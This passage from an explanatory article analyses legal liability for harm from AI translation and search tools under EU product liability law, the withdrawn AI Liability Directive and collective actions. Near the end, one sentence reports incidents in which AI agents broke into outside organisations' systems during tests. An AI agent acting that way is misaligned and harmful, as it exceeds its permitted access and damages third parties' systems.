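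Common behaviour can still be careless. Most searches are about trivial things, but the taxpayer had 20,000 euros at stake and an official page one click away. The provider could also cite Pew's 15% to argue that many people open no result even when there is no summary. The taxpayer would therefore need evidence of his own habits, such as a browser history showing that he had opened the tax authority's pages for earlier questions.

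### When the user was careless too

The patient has a better answer, since she couldn't read the original and "twice a day" is a common instruction for medicine. Her case would be weaker if her doctor had told her to take a tablet every second day, if she had photographed a blurred label, or if she had kept taking the tablets after becoming ill.

In England and Germany, a user's carelessness usually reduces an award in proportion to their share of the blame. American states have different rules.

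| Place | Award if she is 30% to blame | Award if she is 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| England, Germany, California | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Texas | 70,000 | Nothing |
| North Carolina | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the Directive, the injured person's own fault can also reduce or even defeat the claim. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A patient who ignored an update correcting the dosing error could lose part of her award.

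### Disclosure under Article 9

If the EU Directive covers the patient's app, its Articles 9 and 10 reduce the advantage the provider gets from holding most of the evidence. Article 9 applies once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The screenshot, the label and the hospital record should be enough.

The provider must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the log of her translation, tests of dosing phrases in her language and earlier complaints about the same mistake. Under recital 42, the provider may even have to compile existing records into a new document, such as a list of reported dosing errors in each language. The court can require the provider to present evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the raw evidence is millions of lines of log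 data. It can also restrict access to trade secrets.

The duty to disclose can fall on either side. If the provider shows that it needs evidence to defend itself, the patient may have to hand over her phone's translation history or medical records.

Article 9 does not create a right to see evidence before suing, although it leaves in place any national rules that do. It also doesn't require the provider to keep logs. If the provider routinely deletes translations after a week and the patient complains after a month, it can say it has nothing to disclose. A court should be more suspicious if the provider deleted the translation after she complained.

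### The presumptions in Article 10

The patient still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A presumption lets the court treat one of these points as proved until the provider disproves it. Under article 10(2), the court presumes a defect in any of three situations.

The first is that the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence when Article 9 requires it. This gives a company a reason to hand over even embarrassing test results, since it could lose the case by withholding them.

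The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Under Recital 46, this includes products that lack a logging function required by law. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. An ordinary translation app or search engine is probably not high-risk, so the patient could not rely on the missing log for this presumption.

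The third situation is an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, such as the recital's example of a glass bottle that explodes. The patient can argue that a translator has malfunctioned just as obviously when it quadruples a dose. The provider will answer that occasional errors are normal for this technology, and that the presumption is for cases where nobody seriously disputes the defect. The patient's argument seems stronger if the same version makes the same mistake repeatedly.

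Once she has established a defect, and if her injury is typical of such a defect, the court must presume under article 10(3) that the defect caused the injury. An overdose is a typical result of a wrong dosing instruction. If doctors know that too much of this medicine damages the kidneys, the provider would have to prove another cause.

Article 10(4) requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must also show that the defect or causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity. It adds that the claimant must give arguments for the difficulty but need not prove it or explain how the AI system works. The presumption should help claimants most in countries like Germany, where courts normally demand much more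 than a likelihood.

None of these presumptions expressly covers what appeared on the screen. If the patient has no screenshot and the provider has no log, she could argue that proof is excessively difficult under article 10(4), which mentions complexity only as an example. The provider would reply that a missing screenshot is an ordinary gap in the evidence. Her testimony and the hospital note could therefore decide the case.

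### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The presumptions do not help the taxpayer or the roofing firm in the false-accusation example, because the Directive does not cover their losses. Both would have to prove fault under national law. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would not have changed national rules on what counts as fault or which losses are recoverable, so the German taxpayer would still have faced the rule against recovering purely financial loss in tort.

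The articles appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*. Article 3 would have let courts order a provider that had refused a request for evidence to disclose it before a lawsuit. Once a claimant had sued, courts could also have ordered the provider to preserve evidence. The court would have presumed that a defendant who disobeyed such an order during a lawsuit had broken the relevant duty of care.

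Article 4 concerned the link between the provider's fault and the AI system's output. The court would have presumed that link if the claimant met three conditions:

- The provider had broken a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage, or the court had presumed that it did.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
- The output had given rise to the damage.

If the patient had proved that the provider had a duty to test dosing phrases in her language and had not tested them, the court could have presumed that the lack of testing caused the wrong translation. She would still have had to prove that the translation caused her overdose.

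The proposal offered less help to people harmed by free translators and AI summaries than it appeared to. Its rules on disclosure and preservation applied only to high-risk systems. For all other systems, the presumption in Article 4 applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

Recital 15 was an even bigger obstacle. Under it, there was no need to cover damage that follows from a human assessment and a human act when the AI system only provided information or advice. That describes the taxpayer, who read the summary and decided when to file, and probably the roofing firm's customers. The patient could argue that she made no real assessment because she couldn't read the label, but she too acted on information.

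The Commission reasoned that when a person reads the AI output, causation is no harder to prove than in cases without AI. This is true of the link between the output and the loss, but the Commission overlooked the link between the provider's carelessness and the output. That link is equally hard to investigate whether a person reads the output or a machine acts on it.

A September 2024 study for the European Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. That could have brought many free tools under the disclosure rules, but the Commission abandoned the proposal before Parliament voted on it.

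### Why the Commission withdrew it, and the debate about reviving it

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". In April 2025 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave members of the European Parliament two more reasons: member states implement directives differently, and she wanted the AI Act fully in place before proposing new rules (Euronews, 2025). Parliament's consumer-protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

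The argument came up again in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments had been very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of the problem.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. She said that nobody calls such a charger innovative and that the manufacturer has to pay. The German conservative Axel Voss, who had been in charge of the proposal in Parliament, wanted liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime.

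The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari objected to demands for more regulation at a time when European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and she considers the AI Act a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Fines can punish a company without paying its victims, as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei told Soares's publication shortly before the debate, so Kokalari's point about the AI Act does not resolve the complaint about compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison is weak for a different reason, because the new product liability rules already treat software much like a charger when it injures someone. A revived proposal would matter mainly for losses those rules leave out.

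An older objection, that no known case falls outside existing law, is harder to dismiss. A Liberal member raised it in an earlier discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Supporters have not listed failed claims in reply, but people who cannot get evidence seldom sue, so the absence of such cases is weak proof that the law works. Voss replied that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than 27 national ones. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) also calls for common rules, but in a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and so meet one of Virkkunen's objections.

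The renewed interest comes largely from incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing and development. Such a law might not help if a free tool gives someone the wrong dose or deadline. To help users of free tools, a new proposal would have to cover harm from information that people act on and extend disclosure beyond high-risk systems.

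### Small losses and collective actions

Even good rules on evidence don't help someone whose lawsuit would cost more than it could recover. Suppose an AI summary gives the wrong date for claiming a tax credit, and 4,000 readers lose 150 euros each. Their losses total 600,000 euros, but it wouldn't make sense for any one of them to pay an expert to examine a search engine to recover 150 euros.

A collective action spreads the cost of lawyers, experts and disclosure across the group. The Directive lets someone sue on behalf of several injured people where EU or national law allows it. Under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, approved consumer associations can seek compensation for breaches of many EU consumer laws, including those on defective products and digital services. They can also seek an order to stop a breach without proving that any individual lost money, but such an order doesn't provide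 compensation.

Germany has allowed associations to sue for compensation since October 2023. The action must potentially affect at least 50 consumers with essentially similar claims. Consumers and very small businesses must register to join, which they can do until three weeks after the hearing ends. The 4,000 readers would fit this procedure well if they had all seen the same wrong date, but they would still need a legal basis for recovering a purely financial loss, such as a contract with the provider.

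Collective claims are harder to bring when a tool's output varies. If one reader saw the wrong date, another saw the right one and a third never opened the summary, the court has to examine each case separately. American class actions for compensation generally require shared issues to outweigh individual ones, so a provider would emphasise these differences. Arbitration clauses that forbid group claims can stop a class action before a judge considers that question.

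Claimants face a similar problem in English law. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. The claimant wanted the same sum for everyone without proving what had happened to each person, but the court held that the statute required individual proof of damage.

A group could avoid some of these difficulties by suing over a narrow error, such as one dosing phrase that one version of an app consistently mistranslated. The court could decide once whether that version was defective and consider each patient's injury later. Finding the patients would still be difficult, because they may not know that the translation was wrong, and the provider's logs may be the only record of who received it.
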